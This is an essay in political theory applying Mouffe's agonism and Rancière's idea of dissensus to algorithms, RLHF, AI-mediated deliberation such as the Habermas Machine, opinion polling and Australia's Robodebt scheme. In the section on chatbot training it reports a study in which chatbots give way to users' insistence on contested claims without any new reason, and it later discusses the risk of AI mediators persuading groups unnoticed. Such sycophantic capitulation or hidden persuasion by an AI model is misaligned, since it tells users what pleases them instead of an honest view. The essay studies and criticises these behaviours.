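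Dryzek and Niemeyer also warn that a premature meta-consensus might have weakened the campaign against racial discrimination if activists had felt obliged to treat racist values as legitimate. They accept that agonists may insist on keeping any meta-consensus provisional, above all where identities clash, but they think keeping every question permanently open to challenge is a poor rule for other disputes. They have a point, since a jury that kept reopening its list of options would never decide about a road. But the Bloomfield jurors could settle the matter without pretending to be unanimous. If they announced that seven of the twelve favoured closing the road, the public would learn of the disagreement, which a claim of consensus would hide.

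## Mouffe's argument against consensus-seeking AI

The Bloomfield jurors could announce that they had split seven to five, but people who use a search engine or a shopping site usually see only a result. Kate Crawford's *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?* (2016) applies Mouffe's theory to such systems in ten short scenes. Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, argues that engineers design algorithms to pick clear winners from contests over information, and that companies rarely disclose how they design those contests or are held accountable for the design.

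In one scene, a shopper buys a book about data, and Amazon tells her which other books its buyers chose. She cannot find out who these people are, or whether they loved or hated the books. Readers of Amazon's popularity list also saw only the result, not the company's decisions about what popularity means. At first Amazon counted a free copy as a sale, so publishers could raise a title's rank by giving it away. Later it counted a free copy as about a tenth of a sale.

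After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit voted up a theory that a missing student was one of the bombers. Within an hour news organizations were naming him, though he had nothing to do with the attack. Other users had objected, and some had warned of a witch hunt, but the vote count made the site look unanimous.

Crawford does see room for conflict among the people around algorithms, such as employees who argue over a design and outsiders who try to beat it. In 2009 members of the online forum 4chan rigged Time magazine's poll of influential people so thoroughly that the first letters of the top names spelled out their own message. By Mouffe's standard this is a weak form of contest, because the pranksters exploited the poll's rules instead of campaigning for different ones, as an adversary would. Crawford also notes that The New York Times does not disclose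 the exact method behind its bestseller list, so her complaint applies to any hidden choice, whether or not a computer carries it out.

### Many judgements, one reward

Developers usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, fit a reward model that scores each answer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Disagreement among the raters can disappear at two points. The arithmetic below is inferred from how the method works, not taken from a study.

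In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the gap between their scores. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer an answer that favours North's policy and 30 prefer one that favours South's. The gap is ln(70/30), about 0.85. It would be the same if all 100 raters were nearly undecided and each picked North's answer seven times in ten. The scores therefore don't show whether a country has two opposed camps or a mild common leaning.

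Training then uses the gap between the scores to change how often the chatbot gives each answer. Developers commonly penalize a chatbot for straying too far from its original answers. If it originally gave the two answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1, it does best by giving North's answer 70 per cent of the time, which still reflects the raters' preferences. If the weight is 0.1, the odds in favour of North's answer rise to (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so the chatbot almost never gives South's answer. The engineers who chose that weight may have been thinking only about the general quality of the answers. Mouffe insists that whoever excludes an alternative must take responsibility for doing so, but these engineers may not know that they have excluded anything.

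Averaging does not always have this effect. If most raters prefer a third answer that lays out both policies and the dispute between them, the same training will favour that one.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, describe a different loss, which happens inside each conversation. Researchers who want AI to respect many values usually check whether a model's answers cover the range of reasonable views, whether users can steer it towards a chosen set of values, or whether its answers match the spread of views in a population. Vishwarupe and his co-authors accept these aims but consider them incomplete, because no single user sees the full range of answers. A chatbot trained to please may agree with a user in North about growth and with a user in South about equality. Every view then appears somewhere, but no user meets any opposition.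 The paper draws on Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later Rawls rather than Mouffe, but she would recognize the result as a public whose members never face an adversary.

To illustrate the problem, the researchers wrote 198 two-message scripts on health, finance, civic life and three other areas. In each script, a user makes a contested claim and asks for support, then insists without adding evidence. One user, for example, calls mandatory voting disguised authoritarianism and then demands agreement instead of both sides. Three paid coders from outside the team judged whether each reply to the second message marked the limits of the view it expressed, whether it named the conflict of values, and whether it either held firm with a justification or changed for a reason. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is the product of the three judgements, so a reply that fails any of them scores 0.

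| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 scripts) | GPT-4o (100 scripts) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position based on a new reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that only gave in to pressure | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Mean score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both models scored best on claims that anyone could check, such as whether vaccines cause autism, and worst on personal and professional matters, which depended on values. So they gave way most readily in disagreements that facts are least likely to settle.

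Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative. They wrote the scripts themselves, designed the second message as a stress test, and examined two models that now have successors. Their coders also often disagreed at first about why a reply had changed, so the researchers tightened the rules and told coders to count doubtful cases as capitulation. They describe the capitulation rates as lower bounds, but counting doubtful cases this way pushes the rates up.

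Mouffe would also dispute the coders' standard, which counted a change as principled only if a reason had prompted it. She compares a change of political side to conversion. The researchers admit that their rubric raises the question of whose idea of "principled" counts. And a chatbot that kept its position on mandatory voting would not be an adversary in her sense, since it cannot vote or join a party. Users would be arguing with a position that a company had chosen.

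### The Habermas Machine

In the second mechanism, an AI system helps a group write down the views its members share. The best-known experiment is in Tessler, Bakker and colleagues' *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, built a system called the Habermas Machine on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. The system is now old, but the dispute about its purpose continues.

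A group of about five people considered three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to one another. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading drafts. The participants ranked these themselves, wrote private criticisms of the winner, and then ranked a set of revised statements.

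The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one comparison, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs with some training and had no chance to revise after criticism, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. In other groups, the machine revised its statement in response to participants' criticisms, and 64 to 68 per cent of them preferred the revision to its first attempt.

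The researchers also checked whether the machine's statements favoured the majority. On average, 29 per cent of each group was in the minority. By a measure that compares the meaning of texts, the minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

Opinions also moved. The researchers measured agreement in a group as the percentage on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five that split three to two scored 20 and a unanimous one scored 100. After mediation, agreement rose by about eight points on average, the same change as if one person had joined the larger side in one of every five such groups. When people read one another's opinions with no mediator, agreement did not change. But in an exploratory analysis, agreement also rose by a similar amount in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement,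 which suggests that mediation itself, rather than anything special about the AI, brought people together.

Finally, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions they discussed, though the evidence was marginal for three of those five. Support rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the prison population and from 39 to 51 per cent for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker, while opinion on Brexit did not change.

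Much of the later criticism concerns the machine's aim rather than these numbers. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Palomo Hernández's argument that choosing what to optimize, what data to train on and how to combine opinions already involves a view of what deliberation is for. It also reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought people should structure deliberation to end in consensus, which matches Vidiella and Engelken-Jorge's defence of him. The machine's designers credited Habermas with the idea that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions, and trained the system to maximize endorsement. Mouffe's criticism therefore applies more to the machine than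 to Habermas.

### When people freely prefer the machine's statement

An agonist cannot say that the machine forced agreement on anyone. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay by the machine's designers, reports that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view and usually felt that they had influenced the outcome. Mouffe's theory still suggests several objections, though applying it to the machine is an inference.

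The participants did not choose the questions. Researchers gave a language model a few examples and had it generate candidates, then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. In Colorado, by contrast, a gay activist refused to go on until the group had changed the way it framed AIDS. A participant who was asked whether the state should privatise the National Health Service could write that this was the wrong question, but the measure of agreement recorded only how far she agreed or disagreed with a set position. Organisers could easily let groups write their own questions, so this objection concerns the experiment more than the technology. But other projects have had a similar problem. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed ten teams that OpenAI had funded to design public participation in AI. They found that the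 teams shared assumptions they largely left unspoken, and suggested that other forms of participation might come from outside the technology industry.

Some people affected by the questions were also absent. A sample that represents the UK population does not include people abroad who may one day seek asylum there, although the participants became more welcoming to them without hearing from them. The designers acknowledge that deliberation can burden people who are not included, and they hope that AI will let far more people take part. That would not help anyone whom the organizers do not consider a member of the public. Language models may also predict preferences less accurately for participants who do not write standard English.

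The most serious objection is that the Habermas Machine gives people who hold a losing position no way to meet. Tessler and colleagues reply to critics of consensus that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". The follow-up essay adds that a statement could list what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, and that nobody intends the output as binding policy. This would meet much of Mouffe's concern if governments treated such statements as advice and parties went on competing. But a minority view recorded in a joint statement becomes an alternative people can vote for only when its supporters find each other and organize, and participants in the Habermas Machine communicate only with the mediator.

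Larger deliberations might make this worse. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a system which seeks endorsement from thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. As a remedy, the designers propose seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would seek agreement at each table, then within groups of ten tables, then among the groups. Suppose that 300 residents oppose a plan and sit three to a table. If each table's statement leans towards the majority, the next round will start from 100 statements that all lean the same way, and none will represent the opponents. The designers note that residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would help them notice this, but they would then need a way to object.

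The designers could also change whose views the system favours. An earlier version let them choose between a rule that weighs everyone's preferences equally and one that counts only the preferences of the person who dissents most. They call this choice a transparent lever. It is the same sort of choice as the one between two ways of averaging North and South, and Mouffe would ask who gets to make it.

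AI mediation does not have to aim at agreement. In a randomized trial, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*) gave one person in a divisive political conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The assistant made both people more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views in public, without changing their own policy positions. This result is close to Mouffe's idea of turning enemies into adversaries, and it provides a small part of the explanation that Jones found missing from her work. But expressing this willingness after a conversation is much easier than accepting defeat in an election.

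Other developers are moving in the opposite direction. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that the Habermas Machine saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back, and it proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. An agonist would object that people form and change their loyalties by taking part, so a citizen who sends a representative misses the activity that might have changed her, even if it reports her views perfectly.

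### Agreement that a machine produces

A group may also agree because an AI system has changed its members' minds. Experiments have found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. The machine's designers warn in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* that an AI that builds rapport with participants, for example by coaching them one to one, adds risks of manipulation.

Nobody trained the Habermas Machine to persuade, but its reward model learned from ratings that people gave after reading a statement, and a statement that changed a reader's mind could earn as high a rating as one that captured what she already thought. Tessler's team tested for a related problem and found no evidence that groups moved further towards a position when more of the statements leaned that way. They concluded that people had been moved by the content of the statements rather than by mere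 exposure to the majority's view, but this conclusion is compatible with persuasion. Their test also provides little evidence about later systems, which may be far better at persuading people.

Mouffe's theory gives reason to worry that an AI mediator's slant would go unopposed. She can't simply object that a machine changes minds by means other than reasoning, since she thinks political loyalties often change that way. But a canvasser openly works for a party, so householders know whose side he is on and a rival party can send its own canvasser, whereas a mediator is supposed to have no side, so nobody sends a rival. If one slightly slanted system mediated thousands of groups, they might all shift in the same direction, and the organizers could mistake this for a sign that free discussion leads people to the same conclusion. Running the same groups with mediators from several competing suppliers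 would help to detect such a slant.

### Further than Leviathan?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people escape a war of all against all by authorizing a sovereign whom they agree not to challenge. Pascal König's *Dissecting the Algorithmic Leviathan* (2019) compares this state with algorithmic governance, the use of algorithms to steer the behaviour of large numbers of people. König argues that both work best when people comply and give up contestation, and so both eliminate the political. In a summary of the article, he grants that algorithms may respond closely to individual preferences, even very different ones, but holds that this still differs in kind from democratic politics. A navigation app, for example, can give every driver the route she wants, but it does not let the residents of a street argue that through traffic should go elsewhere.

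*Erasing Agonism* (2026), an article in *Philosophy & Social Criticism*, accepts that algorithmic governance resembles Hobbes's scheme in some ways but argues that it goes further in suppressing contestation. Hobbes's text gives this claim some support. He allowed subjects to resist a sovereign who tried to kill them, and to act as they liked where no law applied. His sovereign also rules by issuing commands, which people can recognize, resent and break. An algorithm that decides which job advertisements people see issues no commands, so people who aren't shown an advertisement have nothing to disobey.

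The claim is less convincing for algorithms that officials use to decide individual cases. Someone who loses a benefit knows she has lost it, and she can appeal if the law allows it. Hobbes's sovereign could also imprison or execute opponents, which a ranking system cannot do by itself. Algorithmic governance may therefore prevent more disputes, but a Hobbesian state has harsher means of ending them.

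## Rancière on police, politics and those who are not counted

A right of appeal helps only people whose complaints officials recognize as arguments. Jacques Rancière writes about people whose complaints nobody recognizes as arguments. He began as a historian of French workers, reading what joiners and seamstresses of the 1830s and 1840s had written at night after work. In an interview, Radical Philosophy's *Jacques Rancière*, he said that only Plato and Aristotle had written philosophy dealing directly with the subject of those texts. Both doubted that manual workers were fit to share in ruling.

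Rancière (1996) argues in *O Desentendimento*, the Portuguese edition of *Disagreement*, that political philosophers have mostly tried to get rid of politics by explaining who is fit to govern. In *Dissensus* (2010), he condenses his theory into the essay "Ten Theses on Politics" and replies to his critics.

### Seven titles to rule

In the *Laws*, Plato lists seven titles to rule, meaning qualities that give some people a claim to command others.

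| | Title | Who rules whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parenthood | Parents over children |
| 2 | Noble birth | Nobles over commoners |
| 3 | Age | The old over the young |
| 4 | Mastery | Masters over slaves |
| 5 | Strength | The strong over the weak |
| 6 | Knowledge | Those who know over those who do not |
| 7 | The drawing of lots | Whoever wins the draw over everybody else |

Plato considered knowledge the weightiest title to rule, and technocrats rely on it. Plato's list of titles also includes the drawing of lots, which is odd because winning a draw shows nothing about the winner. Plato called the lot the favour of the gods. Rancière calls it the absence of any title and argues that democracy rests on it.

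He thinks the other six titles belong to relations that are not political. Parents rule a family, masters rule an estate, and people with knowledge rule a school, so a city that relied on one of these titles would be a very large family, estate or school. Aristotle defined the citizen as someone who shares in both ruling and obeying. Being old or learned does not explain why a person should take turns obeying. Politics in Rancière's sense requires government by people who have no more reason to govern than to obey.

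Choosing officials by lottery does not guarantee that everyone is counted. Athenians filled most of their offices by lot, but only adult male citizens were eligible, which excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners. Rancière can accept this because he denies that democracy is a type of regime. He thinks people practise it by upsetting an arrangement of offices, and that no arrangement is permanently democratic.

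Rancière also uses Athens to explain his phrase "the part of those who have no part". The rich could point to their wealth and the nobles to their excellence. The common people, the *demos*, had only their freedom, which the rich and the nobles also had. The *demos* claimed this shared freedom as its own anyway and spoke for the whole city. Rancière thinks politics exists only because people with no special share in the community act as if they were the whole of it.

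### Speech that others hear as noise

Rancière uses "police" for most of what other people call politics. The word covers the order that assigns groups their places, tasks and voice, along with the reasons people give for that order. Police officers are only a small part of it. He defines this order as a count of the parts of society with no void and no supplement. By this count, every place is filled and nobody is left over. He reserves "politics" for the rare acts by which people the count omits show that they belong in it.

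Rancière describes dissensus as two worlds in one. His example is an officer who tells a crowd to move along because there is nothing to see. The officer sees the street as a place for traffic, while demonstrators treat it as a place where citizens or workers appear in public. The two sides disagree about what the street is before they disagree about any demand.

Rancière calls this underlying sense of what people can see, say and hear the distribution of the sensible. "Sensible" here means perceptible by the senses, and the French word for distribution, *partage*, means both sharing and dividing up. People in one society share a world, but that world also divides them into those who take part in common affairs and those who merely live nearby.

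Rancière develops the idea from a passage in which Aristotle says that other animals have a voice, which can express pain and pleasure, but humans also have speech, which can show what is useful or harmful and so what is just or unjust. Rancière replies that somebody has to judge whether a given sound is speech or only voice. When a weaver says that his wage is too low, he may be accusing the mill owner of injustice, while the owner hears only that the man is hungry. Aristotle held that slaves can perceive reason without possessing it.

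Rancière's "disagreement" is therefore narrower than a clash of opinions. Two people may use the same word, such as justice, while one fails to see what the other is talking about, or that the other is arguing at all. Clearer definitions would not help, because the dispute is also about who counts as a speaker. Eurozine's *On Jacques Rancière* quotes his view that humans are political partly because they can put unnecessary words into circulation, and partly because people who claim to speak correctly keep contesting this power.

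The claim that rulers hear only noise is plausible if it means that they can understand every word of a complaint without seeing it as a case that needs an answer. It isn't literally true, since masters gave their slaves complicated orders and expected sensible answers.

### A hill, a courtroom and an election

Roman tradition dates the first secession of the plebeians, Rome's common people, to 494 BC, when they left the city and camped on a hill. In Livy's history, the senator Menenius Agrippa wins them back with a fable about limbs that weaken themselves by refusing to feed the belly. Rancière follows an 1829 retelling by the French writer Pierre-Simon Ballanche, who sets the scene on the Aventine and thinks Livy missed the point of the quarrel. In Ballanche's version, the hard-line patricians see no reason to negotiate because they believe that plebeians, who have no family name to hand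 down, do not speak but only make a kind of lowing.

The plebeians respond by acting as patricians do. They choose representatives, consult oracles and pronounce curses, and when Menenius has finished his fable, they thank him and ask for a treaty. Menenius has undermined his own message, because in explaining to the plebeians why they must obey, he assumed that they could understand him. The senate concludes that it has to talk to the plebeians because they can speak. The story is an illustration rather than evidence, since Livy wrote more than four centuries after the supposed event and Ballanche invented freely.

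In January 1832 a French court tried the revolutionary Auguste Blanqui. When the judge asked his profession, he said "proletarian". The judge objected that this was not a profession, and Blanqui replied that it was the profession of thirty million Frenchmen who lived by their labour and had no political rights. The judge then let the clerk write it down. Rancière points out that the judge used "profession" to mean a trade, while Blanqui used it to mean a declaration that he belonged to a class that appeared in no register. Blanqui was not a manual worker himself. He was the son of a government official and had studied law and medicine.

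In 1848 France gave the vote to all adult men and called it universal suffrage. The next year Jeanne Deroin, a seamstress who had become a teacher and journalist, stood for the legislative assembly, although the law barred women from standing. Her campaign forced the republic to face a contradiction, because either women were not part of the people or the suffrage was not universal. Steven Corcoran, the editor and translator of *Dissensus*, cites Rancière's formula that women and workers of the period showed that they did not have the rights that they had, since the constitution promised equality to all and they lacked it. They also showed that they had the rights that they did not have, since they were already speaking and campaigning as citizens.

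### Equality as an assumption

Rancière turns Menenius's difficulty into a general argument. To obey an order, a person must understand both the order and that he has to obey it. Rancière infers that anyone who can do this is already the equal of whoever gives the order, so every hierarchy depends on an equality that it denies. The argument refutes the patricians who heard the plebeians' speech as lowing, but it does not show that all intelligences are equal, because two people can share a language and still differ greatly in what they know or can do.

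Rancière, however, treats equality as a starting assumption rather than a finding. His model is Joseph Jacotot, an exiled French teacher who in 1818 had students in Leuven who spoke Flemish, which he could not speak. He gave them a French novel with a Flemish translation and told them to learn the French by comparing the two. They learned to write it well without his explaining it. Jacotot decided to assume that all people have equal intelligence and to see what they could do on that assumption.

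Rockhill and Watts (2009), in *Jacques Rancière*, a collection of essays on his work, explain that he regards equality as "a presupposition to be verified" and not as something the state owes its citizens. He uses "verify" in an unusual sense, to mean making real what one has presupposed rather than measuring it. Deroin, for instance, addressed the voters as a fellow citizen, and in doing so demonstrated the political ability that her opponents said women lacked.

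This kind of verification can hardly fail, because if Jacotot's students had learned nothing, he could have said that they hadn't applied themselves. The assumption of equality works more like the presumption of innocence, which a court adopts before it hears any evidence. On this reading, which goes a little beyond Rancière's own words, anyone who wants to exclude people from a common decision bears the burden of proof, and no examination result will meet it.

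Olsen (2021), in *Rancière's Two Theses on Politics*, calls the equality of intelligence a founding fiction. Rancière admires Plato for admitting that a city rests on a "noble lie", and on Olsen's reading he offers his own myth in the hope of moving people to act. If so, whether the assumption of equality is true matters less than whether acting on it opens more possibilities than it closes.

### Why he calls consensus the end of politics

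In the last of the ten theses, Rancière defines consensus as the reduction of politics to police. He means that people treat the situation itself, including who the parties to it are, as beyond dispute, not that they agree too much. His preface to *Disagreement* describes parliaments whose members believe that they have no choice about decisions, and that all they have left to do is adapt to the world market and share out the gains and costs.

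Corcoran divides this into two operations. One turns the people into a population, a total that sociologists can break down into categories. The other makes governing the business of professional politicians and their experts, who choose among the few options that the facts seem to allow. Rancière calls the resulting system, in which opinion polls stand in for the people, post-democracy.

Suppose a ministry, a union and an employers' federation settle the wages of office cleaners using figures on prices and jobs that all three accept. A cleaner without residence papers belongs to none of the delegations. The negotiators have not voted to exclude her, and they may think the settlement fair. Corcoran writes that people in her position are no longer excluded but "simply drop outs". For Rancière, politics would begin only if she and others like her acted as parties to the matter, for example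 by striking.

Olsen notes that experts in Western countries shared a Keynesian consensus until the crisis of the 1970s, when a neoliberal one quickly replaced it. The recommended policies changed, but experts still claimed that their knowledge entitled them to govern everyone else. People who oppose only the policies of an expert consensus may therefore end up with another expert consensus.

Yet agreed facts can also help people whom an order neglects. Campaigners for equal pay have used official wage statistics to show that employers paid women less for the same work. Rancière is right that figures cannot determine who is a party to a dispute, but his hostility to shared descriptions of a situation makes it easy to overlook how they can help people challenge it.

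### The dispute with Lefort

Rancière agrees with Lefort that in a democracy power belongs to nobody, but in the fifth thesis he disputes the reason. Lefort traced this void to the revolutionaries' destruction of the king's symbolic body. For Rancière, the void is the absence of any title to rule, and it did not require killing a king, since the Athenians drew lots long before English lawyers developed the doctrine of the king's two bodies. He says that the people has two bodies of its own, the population that officials can count and the *demos* that speaks up as more than that count. East German crowds showed the difference in 1989 when they shouted "We are the people" at a state that already claimed to represent the people.

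The dispute affects how much a democrat should fear such crowds. If democracy begins with a lost body, its citizens will be tempted to rebuild one, and any crowd that speaks as the people may look like the start of totalitarian rule. Rancière denies that democracy has this origin, so he need not treat popular movements with special suspicion.

Deroin's campaign shows what Rancière's version adds. In 1849 France had a president with a fixed term, and parties competed for seats, so by Lefort's standard nobody owned the place of power. Yet women, half the adult population, were barred from competing for it, and they first voted only in 1945. Lefort could reply that open conflict lets people demand new rights. Rancière's version also does less to explain why rulers who claim to embody a nation attract so many followers, the problem Lefort most wanted to solve.

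### The difference from Mouffe

Mouffe and Rancière both reject consensus, but they mean nearly opposite things by "politics". The institutions and practices that Mouffe calls politics are what Rancière calls police. Mouffe starts with adversaries who already accept each other's right to speak, and asks how they can go on fighting without becoming enemies. Rancière starts earlier, when one side doesn't think the other has anything to say. The plebeians became the patricians' adversaries in Mouffe's sense only after they had made Menenius answer them.

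He also denies that politics is a contest between groups that already exist. "Proletarian" named no trade, and French law did not recognize women as a political body that could put up a candidate. Rancière calls the formation of a political subject subjectivation. People step out of the identities the police order gave them, such as joiner or wife, and speak under a name that others can also take up, as the educated Blanqui did with "proletarian". Mouffe and Laclau also held that struggles shape the groups that take part in them, so the contrast with Mouffe here is easy to exaggerate.

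Mouffe and Rancière differ more deeply over what sort of "we" results from conflict. Mouffe thinks that every "us" needs a "them", so even the most inclusive order excludes somebody. Rancière's political subjects claim the equality of anyone with anyone, including their opponents. Corcoran insists that dissensus therefore has nothing to do with Schmitt's division between friend and enemy. In Ballanche's story, the patricians lose a privilege but keep their place in the city, and the treaty binds both sides.

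Rancière thus has a test for politics that Mouffe lacks. Men organizing in 1849 to keep women off the ballot would have had passions, a shared identity and an opponent, but their claim would have reduced equality, so it would not have been politics in his sense. The test is less helpful when both sides appeal to equality. Parents who want public money for religious schools may say the state should treat every faith alike, while other parents say all children should attend the same schools. Mouffe's theory suits this dispute better. It also suits the quarrel between North and South, both of which are already counted.

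### Can anyone build on something so brief?

Rancière describes politics as a provisional accident in the history of domination, which may or may not occur. In a chapter of Rockhill and Watts's collection, the philosopher Peter Hallward praises Rancière for starting from equality but objects to his comparing politics with theatre. Hallward worries that the comparison may deprive Rancière's ideas of their power to bring about concrete change. A movement has to last longer than a performance, so it needs members, money and a way to decide when to compromise.

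Deroin's life supports the objection. Besides standing for election, she helped build a federation of workers' associations, for which she went to prison. Rancière's theory explains well why her candidacy mattered, but it offers almost no advice on how to run a federation or protect it from the authorities.

In a Spanish article on Rancière, Quintana (2019) disputes the reading of emancipation as a passing event that leaves no mark on the common world. She thinks critics who see only a dichotomy between politics and police miss his method, which she calls aesthetic and cartographic because it maps shifts in what people can perceive and do. Rancière makes a similar reply in "The Use of Distinctions". Once legislators write the word equality into the law, or a state begins to count votes equally, politics has a lasting effect, even inside a police order. Deroin could stand as she did because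 the revolution of 1848 had promised universal suffrage. In the Roman tradition, the plebeians came back from their hill with tribunes, officials of their own whom patricians could not lawfully harm.

This answers the charge that nothing lasts, but people would need to turn to other writers to learn how to make a gain last.

### Who finds the courage to speak?

The political theorist Lois McNay, in *The Misguided Search for the Political* (2014), argues that much radical democratic theory, Rancière's included, suffers from "social weightlessness", a term she takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Such theories describe political action but leave out the conditions that make it hard. Poverty and humiliation can leave people tired, ashamed or convinced that public matters are for others, and this keeps many of them from ever reaching a courtroom or ballot. On this view, Blanqui's good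 education matters because it had taught him how to talk back to a judge.

Rancière knows these conditions from his archives, but he had reasons not to build his theory on them. The literary scholar Kristin Ross, in the same collection, quotes his complaint that the social sciences tended to turn social and cultural difference "into destiny". Sociologists who explain why workers cannot speak may not listen when workers do. One of the workers whose writings he read, the joiner Louis Gauny, wrote philosophy. Gauny and the seamstress Deroin are both counterexamples to any theory that ties people's thoughts to their trade.

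But an archive contains only what people wrote down, so it cannot show how many joiners had the same thoughts and were too exhausted to write. Assuming that they are equally intelligent does not give them the time to do so. McNay's objection does not refute Rancière's claim about what people are capable of, but it does suggest that a movement that takes the claim seriously should also fight for shorter working hours.

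Todd May's chapter in the collection applies the theory to a case in Clemson, South Carolina. In 2001 a car struck and killed Kashef White, a young African American man, and many African American residents were angry at how the police handled the case. Local officials generally denied that racism existed in the town. May argues that Rancière's distinction helps activists see the difference between this defence of the existing order and the claims of residents who say that order has wronged them.

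### Better and worse police

Olsen makes the harsher charge that Rancière's theory encourages the fatalism Rancière detests. In the theory, every institution is unequal by nature, and nobody can ever build equality into one. Olsen thinks this is especially likely to make people fatalistic if they are not yet politically active, since they learn that whatever they win will become one more police order. Rancière would want people to respond to the contradiction between equal minds and unequal institutions by acting, but Olsen expects that many of them will not.

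The charge assumes that politics and police are two separate worlds. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Samuel Chambers's book *The Lessons of Rancière*, Chambers rejects this reading and argues that politics and police blend without merging into a third thing, and that there is no pure politics to achieve. In "The Use of Distinctions", Rancière admits that he probably encouraged the dualist reading, but he also denies that any "world of pure politics" exists apart from a world of mixture.

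Rancière's cases support Chambers. Blanqui made his claim in answer to a routine question, and it took effect when a clerk wrote it on a court record. Deroin made hers by running in an election she could not lawfully enter. A strike can be an ordinary negotiation over pay, but it becomes politics in Rancière's sense if the strikers make the running of the workplace a concern of the whole community. So whether an event happened in a parliament or in the street does not settle whether it belongs to police or politics.

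Mixture also makes it possible to compare institutions. In *Disagreement* Rancière says that one police order may be infinitely preferable to another, and that police can provide all sorts of good things. He thinks the better order is the one that egalitarian break-ins have most often jolted out of its supposedly natural course, not the one closest to nature or to the science of legislators. By this standard, a country where women vote and workers may organize is much better than the France of 1832, although it is still a police order. Olsen's fatalist therefore has no good reason to stay at home, because what people win can make the next order better.

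The standard still measures how often people have disrupted an order in the past, not directly how its members live. A state might go through repeated egalitarian revolts and treat people badly after each, while a neighbour with fewer revolts paid decent pensions. Rancière could call those pensions good, but his theory would not help the neighbour's parliament decide how large they should be. It would help more with deciding whether resident foreigners should have a say in that decision.

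## AI administration as a complete police order

In *Disagreement*, Rancière describes post-democracy as a society whose experts believe they have already counted everyone and present the people so fully that nobody seems to be missing. He calls this ideal an "uninterrupted count", in which the total of public opinion is the same thing as the people. He thinks a democracy instead needs a "sphere of appearance", where people can show that they are something other than what the records say, as Deroin did when she stood for election.

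### Opinion polls

His main example is the opinion poll, which may seem an odd target. Griessl (2022), in *From Skopein to Scraping*, gives the case for polls before criticizing them, drawing on Rancière. Random sampling gives every member of a population an equal or known chance of answering, so a pollster may well reach a cleaner who belongs to no union and never writes to a minister. The political scientist Sidney Verba argued in 1995 that surveys therefore come closer to equal representation than letters or protests, which come mostly from people with time and money. Without surveys, he said, politicians would still follow opinion, but it would come from "the better parts of town".

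But many people don't answer pollsters, and the young answer less often than the old. Pollsters sort the population into groups by traits such as age, sex and income, and estimate the views of those who don't answer from the answers of others in their group. The members of a group have never met and did not ask to belong to it. Rancière compares the result to a virtue in Plato's ideal city, where each person stays in her place and holds the opinion that goes with it. When people complain that nobody has counted them, the pollster can reply that the figures already include them.

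Griessl goes too far in concluding that polling data stop minorities from challenging their exclusion because the data come to be treated as the facts themselves rather than a picture of them. In 1948 George Gallup's polls predicted that Thomas Dewey would win the American presidency, but voters elected Harry Truman. Griessl also describes the French "statactivists", who produce rival statistics under the slogan "another number is possible". In a country with elections and more than one source of statistics, people can still discover that the data were wrong.

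### Recording everyone

Griessl thinks newer methods make the problem worse. Analysts now infer public opinion from the traces people leave when they shop or chat online, a practice the political scientist Lena Ulbricht calls "demos scraping". The people they study become participants in politics without knowing it.

An AI administration could go further, though this is an inference from Griessl's argument. It would not need a sample, since it would hold records on everyone, and it could predict a demand before anyone made it. Suppose travel data show that night cleaners in a city of 200,000 people walk home for an hour, and the system adds a bus. The cleaners are better off, and most of them would surely rather have the bus than a campaign for one. But they have not met one another or asked why offices must be cleaned at night. If 1,000 of them later block a street and say that they speak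 for the whole city, the system can record the size and mood of the crowd and slightly raise the weight on transport. It would then have responded to them as 0.5 per cent of the population and, in Rancière's terms, missed their claim to speak for the whole city.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler system than this, but it shows what can happen when people dispute an official record of themselves. Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits, requires recipients to report their income every fortnight. From 2015 it compared these reports with the tax office's records of annual income, and in 2016 it automated most of the process. If the figures did not match and the recipient did not supply proof of her pay, sometimes from years earlier, the system divided her annual income by 26 and assumed she had earned that amount every fortnight.

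If a woman claimed benefits for six months with no income, then worked for six months at A$2,000 a fortnight, Centrelink's system would average her annual income of A$26,000 over the whole year. It would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income, and demand that she repay most of her benefits. Centrelink went from pursuing about 20,000 income mismatches a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week by the end of 2016.

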